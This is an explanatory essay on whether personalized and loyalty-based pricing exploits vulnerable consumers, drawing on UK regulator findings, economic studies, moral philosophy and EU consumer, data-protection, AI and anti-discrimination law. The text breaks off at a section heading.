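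According to its summary, one in three people who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. That doesn't show that vulnerable people were more likely to pay high prices unless we know how common those characteristics were among everyone else. The survey asked about poor health, major life events, low resilience to shocks and low financial capability, and none of these was consistently more common among high-margin customers.

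Income was more clearly linked to margins on policies that covered both a building and its contents, where customers with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. The FCA found no evidence that these pricing practices gave people on low incomes better access to insurance.

### Loyalty penalties in other markets

Loyalty penalties also occur outside insurance. After a complaint by the charity Citizens Advice, the CMA's *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018) examined five UK markets and put the total penalty at about £4 billion a year. *Existing customer penalty charges targeted in new reforms* breaks down the estimate.

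| Market | Estimated annual loyalty penalty |
|---|---|
| Cash savings | £1.1 billion |
| Broadband | £1.0 billion |
| Mortgages | £0.8 billion |
| Home insurance | £0.7 billion |
| Mobile contracts | £0.3 billion |

The number of people affected ranged from under one million in mortgages to more than 12 million in home insurance. In some of these markets, a supplier can impose the penalty without predicting anything about an individual, simply by raising everyone's price when an introductory deal ends or leaving existing customers on an expensive old tariff.

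The CMA said that people with low incomes, poor mental health or difficulty using online services "may be more at risk" of paying the penalty. This is plausible because switching takes effort, but the CMA lacked the data to measure it. It recommended that regulators study whether they could match price records to a large recurring survey. The matched data would show whether vulnerable people pay more and whether the same people lose out in several markets.

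### Mortgage rates and ride fares

Lenders have more reason than most sellers to charge different prices, because some borrowers are more likely to default. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace (2022) compared US borrowers whose mortgages were guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that take on the default risk for a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders pay the same fee for borrowers in the same category, so a difference in default risk cannot explain why a lender charges one of them more.

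Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates. In a 2019 version of the study, the gap was 0.079 percentage points for home purchases and 0.036 points for refinancing. On a $300,000 purchase loan, the purchase gap adds about $237 in interest in the first year. The 2022 version, which also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), estimates the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year. On the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the gaps were similar for online lenders that relied on algorithms and for other lenders.

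A mortgage's price includes both the interest rate and any "points" the borrower pays upfront to lower it. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that differences in points offset the interest rate gaps between minority and white borrowers on FHA loans, and that lenders offered both groups the same choices between points and rates. Their result doesn't establish the same for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but a gap in rates alone may overstate the difference in what borrowers pay. Even a gap in total cost would not show whether lenders were responding to ethnicity, to less comparison shopping or to something else.

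Evidence on ride fares is more limited. Pandey and Caliskan (2021) matched 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago to census data and found higher fares in neighbourhoods with larger non-white populations, more poverty, younger residents and higher levels of education. The trip records did not identify the riders, and traffic or a shortage of drivers could also raise fares in a neighbourhood.

The 2026 fare test by Consumer Reports does not show whether poorer, older or disabled riders paid more. According to a letter published by Senator Lee's office, which cites the test, riders need to know whether their fares depend on personal characteristics or inferred willingness to pay. The Instacart test did look for links between grocery prices and personal characteristics but found no clear ones.

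### Paying more because of vulnerability

To show that people pay more because they are vulnerable, a researcher has to rule out other explanations, but holding too much constant can hide the effect. Suppose new insurance customers pay £200 and long-standing ones pay £300. Half of the customers who are confident with money are long-standing, compared with 80 percent of those who are not confident. The less confident group pays £30 more on average, but comparing only customers who have been with the insurer equally long would show no difference.

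| | Confident with money | Not confident with money |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are long-standing customers | 50% | 80% |
| New customer's price | £200 | £200 |
| Long-standing customer's price | £300 | £300 |
| Average price | £250 | £280 |

The £30 difference disappears among customers who have stayed equally long. But if low confidence keeps people from switching, it is also why they pay more.

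The FCA's result on age has the same problem. Older people were more common among the home insurance customers on whom insurers made high margins, but the FCA found no consistent evidence that they paid more than younger people who had been with their insurer equally long. Even if insurers didn't charge more for age itself, older people could have lost money if age-related difficulties made them less likely to switch.

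The FCA's survey supports part of this explanation. In home insurance, 12 percent of respondents had renewed automatically without doing research. The share was 23 percent among people with low financial resilience and 25 percent among those who were not confident managing money. Insurers earned higher margins on home customers on automatic renewal, and at least one charged them more because its model used automatic renewal as a sign of willingness to pay. Some people therefore probably paid more because of their vulnerability, but the findings do not show how much more, since the FCA did not trace the effect of vulnerability on renewal decisions through to prices.

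Ru and Schoar (2016), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, come closer to showing that sellers target customers who are likely to make mistakes. They studied credit card offers mailed to US households and found that less educated people received offers with lower introductory interest rates but higher late and over-limit fees. Companies offered cards that earned air miles mainly to the most educated people, and relied much less on such fees for those cards. The bank in Heidhues and Kőszegi's example treats naive customers much as these companies treated less educated people.

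Ru and Schoar tested whether the higher fees simply covered a greater risk of default. When US states made unemployment insurance more generous, borrowers were better able to repay after losing a job, so fees that covered default risk should have fallen. Instead, card companies relied on them more. This suggests that the companies saw late fees as a way to profit from borrowers' mistakes, and used them less when the same borrowers were more likely to default.

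Even this study does not measure what vulnerable people lost, because it covers the terms of offers and not the fees people later paid. A less educated customer who always paid on time could have gained from the low introductory rate. Education is also an imperfect measure of who will misjudge a fee. The results are strong evidence that card companies designed offers around likely mistakes, but they do not show that every customer who received such an offer was vulnerable or paid more.

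## What makes a price exploitative

To exploit someone, in the sense that concerns moral philosophers, is to take unfair advantage of that person's vulnerability. Evidence that vulnerable people pay more therefore doesn't settle whether sellers exploit them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a chess player who attacks a weak defence takes advantage of an opponent, but not unfairly. The entry also describes exploitation that leaves its victim better off. A man who sells water for $1,000 to a hiker dying of thirst in the desert may save her life, but most philosophers would still say that he exploits her. To apply this definition to prices, we need to know who is vulnerable and which gains are unfair.

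### Who counts as vulnerable

Regulators have traditionally identified vulnerable consumers by group traits such as old age, disability, poor health or low income, and legal definitions grew out of lists of these traits. Such traits are easy to record and write rules about, but they are a poor guide to who is vulnerable. For example, a retired insurance broker of 80 may be harder to overcharge than a 30-year-old whose father died yesterday.

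The legal theorist Martha Fineman rejects such lists. She argues that vulnerability is a universal and constant part of being human, because anyone can fall ill or lose a livelihood, and everyone depends on institutions they don't control. People differ in their resilience, meaning the money, relationships and public support they can draw on when something goes wrong. Fineman is mainly concerned with what the state owes its citizens. Her theory is less useful for judging a single price, because under it every buyer is vulnerable.

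The philosopher Robert Goodin describes a person as vulnerable to someone in particular, whose choices can affect her interests. A diabetic in a town with one pharmacy depends on its pharmacist for insulin, and a second pharmacy would remove most of that dependence. Goodin holds that people have a duty to protect those who depend on them in this way, whatever caused the dependence.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, treats vulnerability as temporary. A shopper who is careful at noon may be tired and anxious at midnight, and a seller with enough data can learn when to approach her. The seller can also make her vulnerable, for instance with a countdown clock. Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax, Joanna Strycharz and Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz go further and argue that digital markets make all consumers vulnerable, because the seller designs the screen, watches how each visitor responds and keeps adjusting it.

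If everyone online is vulnerable, however, vulnerability does not help identify exploitative prices. Goodin's and Calo's accounts of vulnerability are more useful because they depend on whether the customer could buy elsewhere and whether the seller's data revealed a moment when she was less able to protect herself, both of which vary from sale to sale.

### Measures of an unfair gain

One might expect a fair price to split the gains from a sale equally. If a product is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c, then at a price p the seller's share of the gains is

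(p − c) / (v − c)

Suppose the hiker values her life at $1 million and the water cost the seller almost nothing. If he sells it to her for $1,000, he gets about 0.1 percent of the gains from the trade. Judged by how the gains are divided, she is exploiting him, which is absurd.

In his 1996 book *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer instead proposed comparing the price p with p*, the price the product would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side lacks information or faces undue pressure. The unfair gain is then p − p*. If competing sellers would bring water to that part of the desert for $10 a bottle, the unfair gain is $990, however highly the hiker values her life.

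John Locke used a similar standard in 1661. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where there was near famine, than in Ostend, because the higher price was the going rate in Dunkirk. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. Locke's distinction resembles the one between dynamic and personalized pricing, because scarcity raised the price of corn for everyone, while the price of the anchor depended on one captain's need.

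The competitive benchmark has several weaknesses. Pressure on a buyer doesn't always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich and has no complaint about it. A gap in information doesn't always make a price unfair either, since professors can fairly charge for teaching students what they don't know. The benchmark is also hard to define for some products. In textbook competition, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, which for a software download is close to zero. Nobody would develop the software at that price. Elegido (2011), in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination*, argues that sellers often have to charge different prices to supply a product at all, and that many who do so earn no more than an average return.

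A competitive price may also be too high. Under the definition in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging* (Kominers and Dworczak, 2025), gouging occurs in a competitive market when a price below the market-clearing level would raise total welfare. If generators are scarce after a storm, rich households with little need for them may buy some at the market-clearing price, while poor households that need them more go without. There would be no unfair gain here under Wertheimer's benchmark, though he accepted that a competitive price might be unjust for other reasons.

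In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Mikhail Valdman argues that it is wrong to take an excessive gain from someone who cannot reasonably refuse the offer. This explains why overcharging the hiker seems so much worse than overcharging a collector for a poster. It is less useful for explaining cases where customers could easily refuse but don't notice that they are overpaying.

Ruth Sample argues that exploitation is a failure to respect a person's value. A seller can do this by ignoring what the buyer needs for her well-being or by profiting from an injustice done to her. Critics reply that two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's basic needs, and that someone can cheat a rich man on the price of his yacht. Basic needs therefore seem a better guide to how serious exploitation is than to whether it has occurred.

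### From a personal price to exploitation

The argument that a personal price exploits a buyer has three premises:

1. The buyer is vulnerable.
2. The seller's extra gain comes from that vulnerability.
3. The extra gain is unfair.

In the earlier example, a shop charges a customer $90 for a heater because her boiler has failed and she has a newborn. Suppose it would have charged her $55 if her boiler were working.

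The first premise isn't true of many people who pay high personal prices. Another customer may pay $90 because he is rich or especially dislikes the cold. We can therefore use the argument to condemn particular prices, but not personalized pricing as a whole, unless we define vulnerability to cover everyone. Even then, we would need the other two premises to distinguish exploitative prices from the rest.

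The second premise requires comparing the price with what the seller would have charged if the buyer had not been vulnerable and everything else had stayed the same. The emergency accounts for $35 of the $90 that the mother was charged. Even if all trade profits from need, sellers don't always charge more because of it. Hunger brings in a baker's customers, for example, but it usually doesn't raise the price that any one of them pays. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends many of the sales that others call exploitative, gives the example of a contractor who rebuilds a house after an arson attack. The contractor gains from the owner's misfortune, but he doesn't exploit her if he charges the normal price.

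A seller may also object that it did not know why the customer would pay $90, since its model predicted only that she would. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson proposes that A exploits B only if A gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs B. Under this condition, ignorance excuses a seller that could not have known about the boiler. Ignorance is a weak excuse for a seller that fed searches for "emergency boiler repair" into its model and never asked why they predicted a sale.

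Objections to the third premise often concern responsibility. Hillel Steiner holds that a gain is exploitative only if the buyer would have got better terms had nobody suffered an earlier injustice. A broken boiler is usually just bad luck, so on his view charging its owner more usually isn't exploitative. Zwolinski disagrees that injustice is necessary, arguing that a rescuer who demands everything a stranded traveller owns exploits her even if she got stranded in the desert through her own poor planning. But if sellers always had to protect careless buyers from the consequences of their carelessness, some people would take more risks at sellers' expense. On a middle position, the seller may charge a careless buyer somewhat more, within limits.

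### The non-worseness claim

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight late at night. A room is worth $500 to her, and providing one costs the only nearby hotel $40. The hotel usually charges $150, but its app detects the cancellation and quotes her $400.

| | Traveller's gain | Hotel's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 |
| Personal price of $400 | $100 | $360 |
| Usual price of $150 | $350 | $110 |

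Wertheimer stated, but rejected, the best-known defence of such prices. If the hotel may turn the traveller away, and a sale at $400 benefits both sides, has her consent and harms nobody else, then the sale cannot be morally worse than turning her away. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) defends sellers who sharply raise the price of necessities in an emergency. He argues that laws against gouging are unjustified, and that gouging is permissible and doesn't reflect badly on the seller's character. After all, it would be odd to blame the hotel, which helps the traveller a little, if we don't blame the millions of people who don't help her at all.

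One reply is that the hotel has a duty not to turn her away. If it has empty rooms during a blizzard, refusing her might be as wrong as overcharging her, and the non-worseness claim would not justify either. This reply works better for emergencies than for ordinary shopping, since few people think a shop has a duty to sell anyone headphones.

In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci accepts that refusing can be permissible but distinguishes the value of an outcome from the rightness of an act. The traveller may be better off with a bed at $400 than with none, so outsiders shouldn't block the sale if that would leave her without a room. The hotel can still act wrongly by charging $400, because it could have offered a fair price and outsiders could not. Faraci also points out that a seller cannot answer a complaint about unfairness just by showing that the buyer benefits, unless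 we assume that fairness has no value of its own.

A case devised by the philosopher Joe Horton shows how an act can be wrong even though it does more good than a permissible alternative. As *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* retells it, you can save one or both of two children from a deadly threat, but you will lose your arms in either rescue. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong because you could save both with no further sacrifice. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz argues that this puzzle and the one about exploitation have the same solution, though Horton denies that they do.

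Saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, whereas lowering the price from $400 to $150 costs the hotel $250. But the hotel would still make $110 more by charging $150 than by turning the traveller away, so charging the fair price is no sacrifice compared with refusing.

Zwolinski objects that a seller who could have done nothing shouldn't take on new duties by choosing to help. He writes that "it seems unfair to burden A [the seller] with this extra requirement". In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson (2024) instead defends the seller on the basis of consent. He accepts that an unfair sale would ordinarily wrong the buyer, but argues that she can waive her claim to fair terms, much as a boxer waives the claim not to be hit. Her interests alone cannot explain why she couldn't waive it. Having no sale serves those interests even worse than an unfair sale does, so if they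 were enough to stop her from waiving the claim, they would also give her a right to be sold a room. Most people think sellers have no duty to sell outside emergencies.

On this view, an unfair price wrongs the buyer only if something, such as fraud, invalidates her consent. How the seller set the price therefore matters more. The traveller knows what she is buying and what it costs, but she may not know that the hotel raised the price because her flight was cancelled, or that she might have paid $150 by booking at the desk. Whether that ignorance invalidates her consent is debatable, since buyers rarely know how any seller sets its prices.

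The non-worseness claim has a more practical problem with personalized pricing, because it compares the sale with no sale. A hotel that couldn't personalize its prices would rarely close. It would post one price, and if that price were $150, the traveller would pay $250 less. The claim is strongest for buyers who wouldn't buy at a single price, but they are usually the ones who get the lower personal prices. It can't be used to defend sales that leave the buyer worse off because she misjudged the product.

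### Whether unequal prices are unfair in themselves

Some critics object to unequal prices even when nobody is vulnerable. Marcoux (2006), in *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, quotes the economist Paul Krugman's complaint that "some people pay more just because of who they are". According to Marcoux, this complaint rests on the claims that price discrimination violates a norm of equal treatment and that equal treatment requires one price for everybody.

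Elegido rejects this reasoning. In a newspaper version of his article, he concludes that a price that is itself fair doesn't become unjust because another customer pays less. Suppose a rural train service can cover its costs only by charging commuters $12 and students $5. The commuters pay more, but without the price difference they would have no train. Elegido's argument addresses the complaint about inequality, but it doesn't establish what a fair price is. A seller could exploit a desperate customer even if every other customer were equally desperate and paid the same.

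Jeffrey Moriarty, a business ethicist, thinks retailers that personalize prices online compete unfairly with buyers for a larger share of the gains from a sale. He says retailers should either disclose that they personalize prices or stop doing so. With disclosure, buyers would know to look elsewhere, but that would do little for the stranded traveller, who has no other option.

Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, doubts that telling shoppers about personalized pricing would make it acceptable. He imagines a message telling a shopper named Bill that the seller has calculated the most he would pay for a set of DVDs, $40, and will charge him that, while Alex, whose limit is $16, will pay $16. The message is honest, but Steinberg thinks it shows that the seller doesn't treat Bill and Alex as equals. He accepts that such prices could reduce wealth inequality, because richer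 people would keep less of their money. Coker and Izaret (2020), in *Progressive Pricing*, make an ethical case for personalizing prices.

Steinberg's main objection is that buyers lose the ability to shop around, because every firm charges each buyer the most they will pay. The economic models discussed earlier contradict this assumption about pricing, since rivals who both know a buyer's preferences have reason to undercut each other. The objection is much stronger where there is only one seller, or where a buyer finds only one product acceptable.

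### Five hard cases

The accounts disagree more clearly when we apply them to particular buyers. The five cases below are hypothetical.

- The stranded traveller pays $400 for the room.
- A funeral director's website infers from a family's browsing that a relative died yesterday and that they have contacted no other firm. It quotes $7,000 for a funeral that competitors sell for $4,000.
- A rich man pays $60 for headphones that a shop sells to others for $40.
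- A woman of 82 who has never switched home insurer pays £208 a year, while a new customer with the same risk pays £125.
- A gambler has just lost $500. The betting site predicts that he will try to win it back, and offers him a $50 cash bonus to keep playing.

| Case | Wertheimer: is the price above the competitive level? | Valdman: excessive gain from someone who can't reasonably refuse? | Sample: disregard for basic needs or past injustice? | Ferguson: is consent invalid? |
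|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Yes | Yes | Yes, she needs shelter | Only if the pressure is too great |
| Bereaved family | Yes | Depends on whether they could have called other firms | Only if the cost threatens their basic needs | Only if deception or grief undermines it |
| Rich buyer | Yes, but he isn't vulnerable | No | No | No |
| Loyal customer | Yes | Only if switching is too hard for her | Only if the cost threatens her basic needs | Perhaps, if she never considered the price |
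| Gambler | No, he gets a discount | Yes, if he can't stop | Yes, if his losses threaten his basic needs | Only if compulsion undermines it |

Whether the traveller's price was exploitative depends largely on why it rose. If a storm had stranded hundreds of people and raised the competitive price that night to $300, Wertheimer's measure of the unfair gain would fall from $250 to $100. Kominers and Dworczak's definition could still count $300 as gouging if the rooms went to the richest travellers while families slept on the terminal floor.

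The bereaved family, unlike the traveller, has alternatives. A few phone calls would save them $3,000, so on a strict reading of Valdman's condition they can refuse. But people who are grieving and have to arrange a funeral within days may be unable to compare prices as they would for a sofa. Calo's idea of a temporary vulnerability fits their position well, and the director's website raised its price because it detected that state. There is therefore a strong case for calling the price exploitative, even if the family is well off and nobody lied to them.

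A price above the competitive level isn't enough for exploitation, as the case of the rich buyer shows. He may resent paying $20 more than others, and Moriarty would say the shop should at least tell him that it personalizes prices. But he can walk away, doesn't need the headphones urgently, and knows what they are worth to him. If the shop had instead charged him more because he was drunk, his wealth would not excuse it.

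The insurance customer's £83 gap overstates the unfair gain, because insurers may sell to new customers at a loss and recover the money later. If both customers would pay £150 in a competitive market, she overpays by £58. Whether the insurer exploits her depends largely on why she stays. Some customers in the FCA's survey stayed because they trusted the brand, and a customer who does so knowing roughly what it costs has little reason to complain. Her complaint is much stronger if she stays because she can't use comparison websites or understand a renewal letter. An insurer that raises her price because it predicts she won't leave is then profiting from that difficulty.

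The gambler is the hardest case for accounts based on price, because the site gives him better terms than other customers. Suppose the bonus leads him to bet another $3,000 and the site keeps an average of 5 percent of the money bet. He can expect to lose $150 and get $50 back, for a net loss of $100. The non-worseness claim can't be used to defend the offer unless the enjoyment is worth at least $100 to him. Ferguson notes that valid consent can make it permissible to sell people things that tend to leave them worse off, such as lottery tickets, so on Ferguson's account the question is whether the gambler can still make a considered choice. The timing of the offer counts against the site because it chose the moment when he was least able to stop, which it would not have done by sending every customer a $50 bonus on the same day each month, even if that bonus also led him to bet.

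## EU law on vulnerable consumers and personal prices

EU law allows a seller to charge two people different prices for the same product based on what it knows about them. The seller must usually tell online buyers that an automated system personalized their price, and it must obey general laws on unfair selling, personal data, AI and discrimination. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban some personal prices for minors and vulnerable people. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet agreed on it.

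A single case can show how each rule works. Marta's fridge breaks down, and she opens an app that sells appliances. The app has recorded two declined card payments and several searches for short-term loans, and its model gives her a high score for financial distress. Customers with such scores rarely compare prices when an appliance breaks, so the app charges Marta €420 for a fridge that it sells to most people for €350. It displays the price clearly and tells her nothing false, and she buys the fridge.

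### The general test for unfair practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the main EU law on how businesses may treat consumers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it a "general safety net" in its opening memorandum. The Directive applies before, during and after a sale, both online and in shops, and covers foreign traders that target consumers in the EU.

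Under Article 5(2), a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions:

1. It is contrary to professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of an honest trader in that line of business.
2. It materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer.

A practice distorts behaviour in this sense if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

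The second condition is hard to meet in Marta's case, because she saw the price of €420 and accepted it. An authority would have to identify something that kept her from making an informed decision, such as not knowing that the price was personal. It would also have to show that she would probably have acted differently if she had known, for example by checking another shop. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive, traders may set prices freely as long as they properly inform consumers about the total cost and how it is calculated.

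The trader behind the app could not defend the price by arguing that only one person was quoted it. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that giving false information to a single customer can be an unfair practice. If the trader had told Marta that €420 was its usual price, the authority could also rely on the Directive's separate ban on misleading statements, which requires no proof that the trader breached professional diligence.

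### The average consumer after *Compass Banca*

In EU law, the average consumer is a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. National courts decide how such a person would typically react and don't need a survey to do so. Critics have long objected that real shoppers are less careful.

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice considered whether the average consumer is the fully rational decision-maker of economic theory or someone with ordinary human limitations. An Italian court had referred the question in a case about a fine that Italy's competition authority imposed on the lender Compass Banca. The lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, which could make customers think they had to buy both. The Court kept the existing definition of the average consumer, but held that it leaves room for constraints on people's decisions, such as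 cognitive biases. It also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not automatically aggressive or unfair.

Authorities can therefore use evidence about how people actually choose, but they must show that a bias was likely to materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour in the particular case. General research showing that people under stress search less would not be enough to help Marta. A test showing that users of this app compare more prices once they learn that theirs is personal would be much stronger evidence. The seller raised her price because it had found that customers like her rarely compare, so its records might also help.

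### Vulnerable groups

When a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable to it, Article 5(3) instead requires courts to consider the average member of that group. The vulnerability must result from "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader must have been reasonably able to foresee it.

Financial distress is not on this list. The Commission's guidance treats the list as incomplete and includes vulnerabilities that depend on a person's circumstances, but it does not bind courts.

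An authority could avoid the list by relying on Article 5(2). Under that provision, when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts must consider the group's average member, whether or not the group is vulnerable. The app directs its €420 price at people with high distress scores. According to the guidance, courts can judge a highly personalized practice from the perspective of the one person who experienced it.

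Judging an app's price from the perspective of a typical person in financial distress makes distortion easier to prove, but it does not make the price unlawful. The authority would still have to show that the app breached professional diligence and impaired that person's decision.

### Aggressive practices

Articles 8 and 9 deal with aggressive selling. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change her decision. Courts consider, among other things, the timing of the practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The second factor is the closest the Directive comes to the idea of exploitation discussed earlier.

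Exploiting a consumer's misfortune counts as an aggressive commercial practice only if it involves harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means using a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. *Orange Polska* (2019) concerned phone contracts that customers had to sign while a courier waited. The Court of Justice held that influence can be undue even if it is lawful, but it must involve pressure that actively forces the consumer's will.

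A clearly displayed price of €420 may not be pressure. Marta would have a stronger case if the app repeatedly warned her that the fridge was about to sell out, just after her bank had declined a payment. An authority would have to prove that the app's operator knew of her difficulties, that they were serious enough to impair her judgement, and that the pressure was likely to affect her decision. The Commission's guidance gives the similar example of a lender targeting offers at someone it knows another creditor has turned away for inability to pay. That example concerns targeted offers, so it supports a case against the app's messages better than one against its price.

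### The duty to disclose a personalized price

Since May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to tell consumers, before a contract binds them, if the price was personalized by automated decision-making. The rule applies to contracts made online or otherwise at a distance.

This rule clearly covers Marta's purchase. Nobody has to prove that she was vulnerable, that the price was unfair or that she would have acted differently. Once an authority has shown that the app personalized the price, the app's operator has to prove that it told her. Hiding the personalization may also be a misleading omission under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Member states must give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or termination of the contract.

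But the app can comply by stating in one sentence that it personalized the price automatically. It does not have to tell Marta that her price is higher than usual, which data it used or what others pay, and it can keep charging her €420. Steinberg's imaginary message to Bill, which told him what the seller thought he would pay, disclosed far more than this law requires.

The duty does not cover dynamic pricing that ignores personal data, or purchases in physical shops. The Directive's information rules exclude passenger transport, package holidays and gambling, so the duty would not apply to the ride fares discussed earlier. Since June 2026, a similar duty has applied to financial services sold at a distance.

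### Personal data and automated decisions

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a seller needs a legal basis for every use of personal data and must use the data fairly. Article 22 also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, she can ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it.

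No employee chose Marta's price, so the main doubt is whether paying €70 more affects her significantly. In guidelines finalized in 2018, EU data protection regulators said, for example, that a price has a significant effect if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product. Marta could still buy the fridge, but the regulators also said that something with little effect on most people can significantly affect people in financial difficulties, and €70 might be a week's food for Marta.

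If Article 22 applies, a personal price would be hard to justify as necessary for the contract, since the app could have sold her the fridge at the usual €350. The app would therefore need her explicit consent. But Heidhues and Kőszegi warn that naive customers may agree too easily, which would weaken this protection.

Two judgments on credit scores help show how far these rights extend. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave it a low score for her. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Companies therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another act on it. If the app bought Marta's distress score from a data broker and drew strongly on it, the broker might be subject to Article 22 as well. But the judgment concerned decisions about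 whether to enter into a contract, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover higher prices.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

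The right to explanation could be the most useful one for Marta, who cannot see what other customers pay. She might learn from an adequate explanation that her price would have been €350 without the declined payments. She would still have to show that Article 22 covers the decision, unless a regulator or court applied the right more widely.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, fits the app's choice of target better. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

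The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban interpret an economic situation mainly as something lasting, but temporary unemployment or excessive debt can also qualify, which helps Marta. One of their examples is an AI system that finds people in severe financial difficulty in poor neighbourhoods and shows them ads for predatory financial products.

The significant-harm condition is hard to meet. Financial harm counts, and the relevant factors under the guidelines include its severity, its duration and the person's vulnerability. A single overcharge of €70 would probably not qualify unless it had serious consequences, such as a missed rent payment. If the app overcharged 10,000 people in Marta's position, it would collect €700,000, but that total would not clearly satisfy the condition because the harm must be significant for an individual. An authority would have a better case against an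 app that overcharged the same people for food every week.

An authority need not prove that the app was meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because a distorting effect is enough. But it would have to show that the system exploited people's economic situation. Under the guidelines, an AI system that treats disadvantaged people worse because of biased training data does not automatically count as exploiting them.

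### Equal-treatment law

EU equal-treatment law covers few characteristics when people buy goods and services. One directive prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin, and another prohibits discrimination by sex. Protection against discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation mainly concerns employment. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive that would extend this protection to goods and services, but national governments have never agreed on the proposal. The EU also limits price differences based on nationality or place of residence.

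Financial distress is not on the EU list, so charging Marta more because she is short of money is not discrimination under these directives. Some national laws go further. Belgium prohibits discrimination based on wealth, and since 2016 France has prohibited discrimination based on economic vulnerability that is apparent or known to the person who discriminates.

The EU directives can still apply because they also cover indirect discrimination. Suppose the app gives high distress scores to 30 percent of its Roma customers and 10 percent of its other customers, and adds €70 to the price for everyone with a high score. The average surcharge is €21 for Roma customers and €7 for the others. A Roma customer could argue that a seemingly neutral rule puts her group at a particular disadvantage. Once she has established facts that suggest discrimination, the seller must show that its rule serves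 a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The seller would struggle to justify the rule by saying that people in distress compare fewer prices. The customer does not have to prove that the seller knew anyone's ethnicity, but she needs figures for both groups.

*CHEZ* (2015) shows that a person outside the disadvantaged group can sometimes complain too. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, and at normal height elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper in the district could rely on anti-discrimination law even if she was not Roma. A similar argument might help anyone who pays more because of a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up.

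### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keep its substance, and add rules on digital selling. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, without 27 national versions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) considers enforcement the more important reason for choosing a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could investigate certain widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

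The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give 2030 as the latest date for full application.

The general test would stay, but Article 5(3), which now describes vulnerability in terms of infirmity, age or credulity, would instead refer to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this language comes from the existing rules on aggressive practices. An authority could therefore use Marta's circumstances to argue for a different standard without first showing that the app put pressure on her.

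The new wording covers financial distress only if it is serious enough to impair judgement. Marta may be thinking clearly when she accepts the €420 price because she needs a fridge tonight. A court might say that financial distress impairs judgement when it leaves someone too anxious or hurried to compare prices. If the court instead required actual confusion, the new test would miss many people who pay more out of need.

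### Personal prices under Article 13

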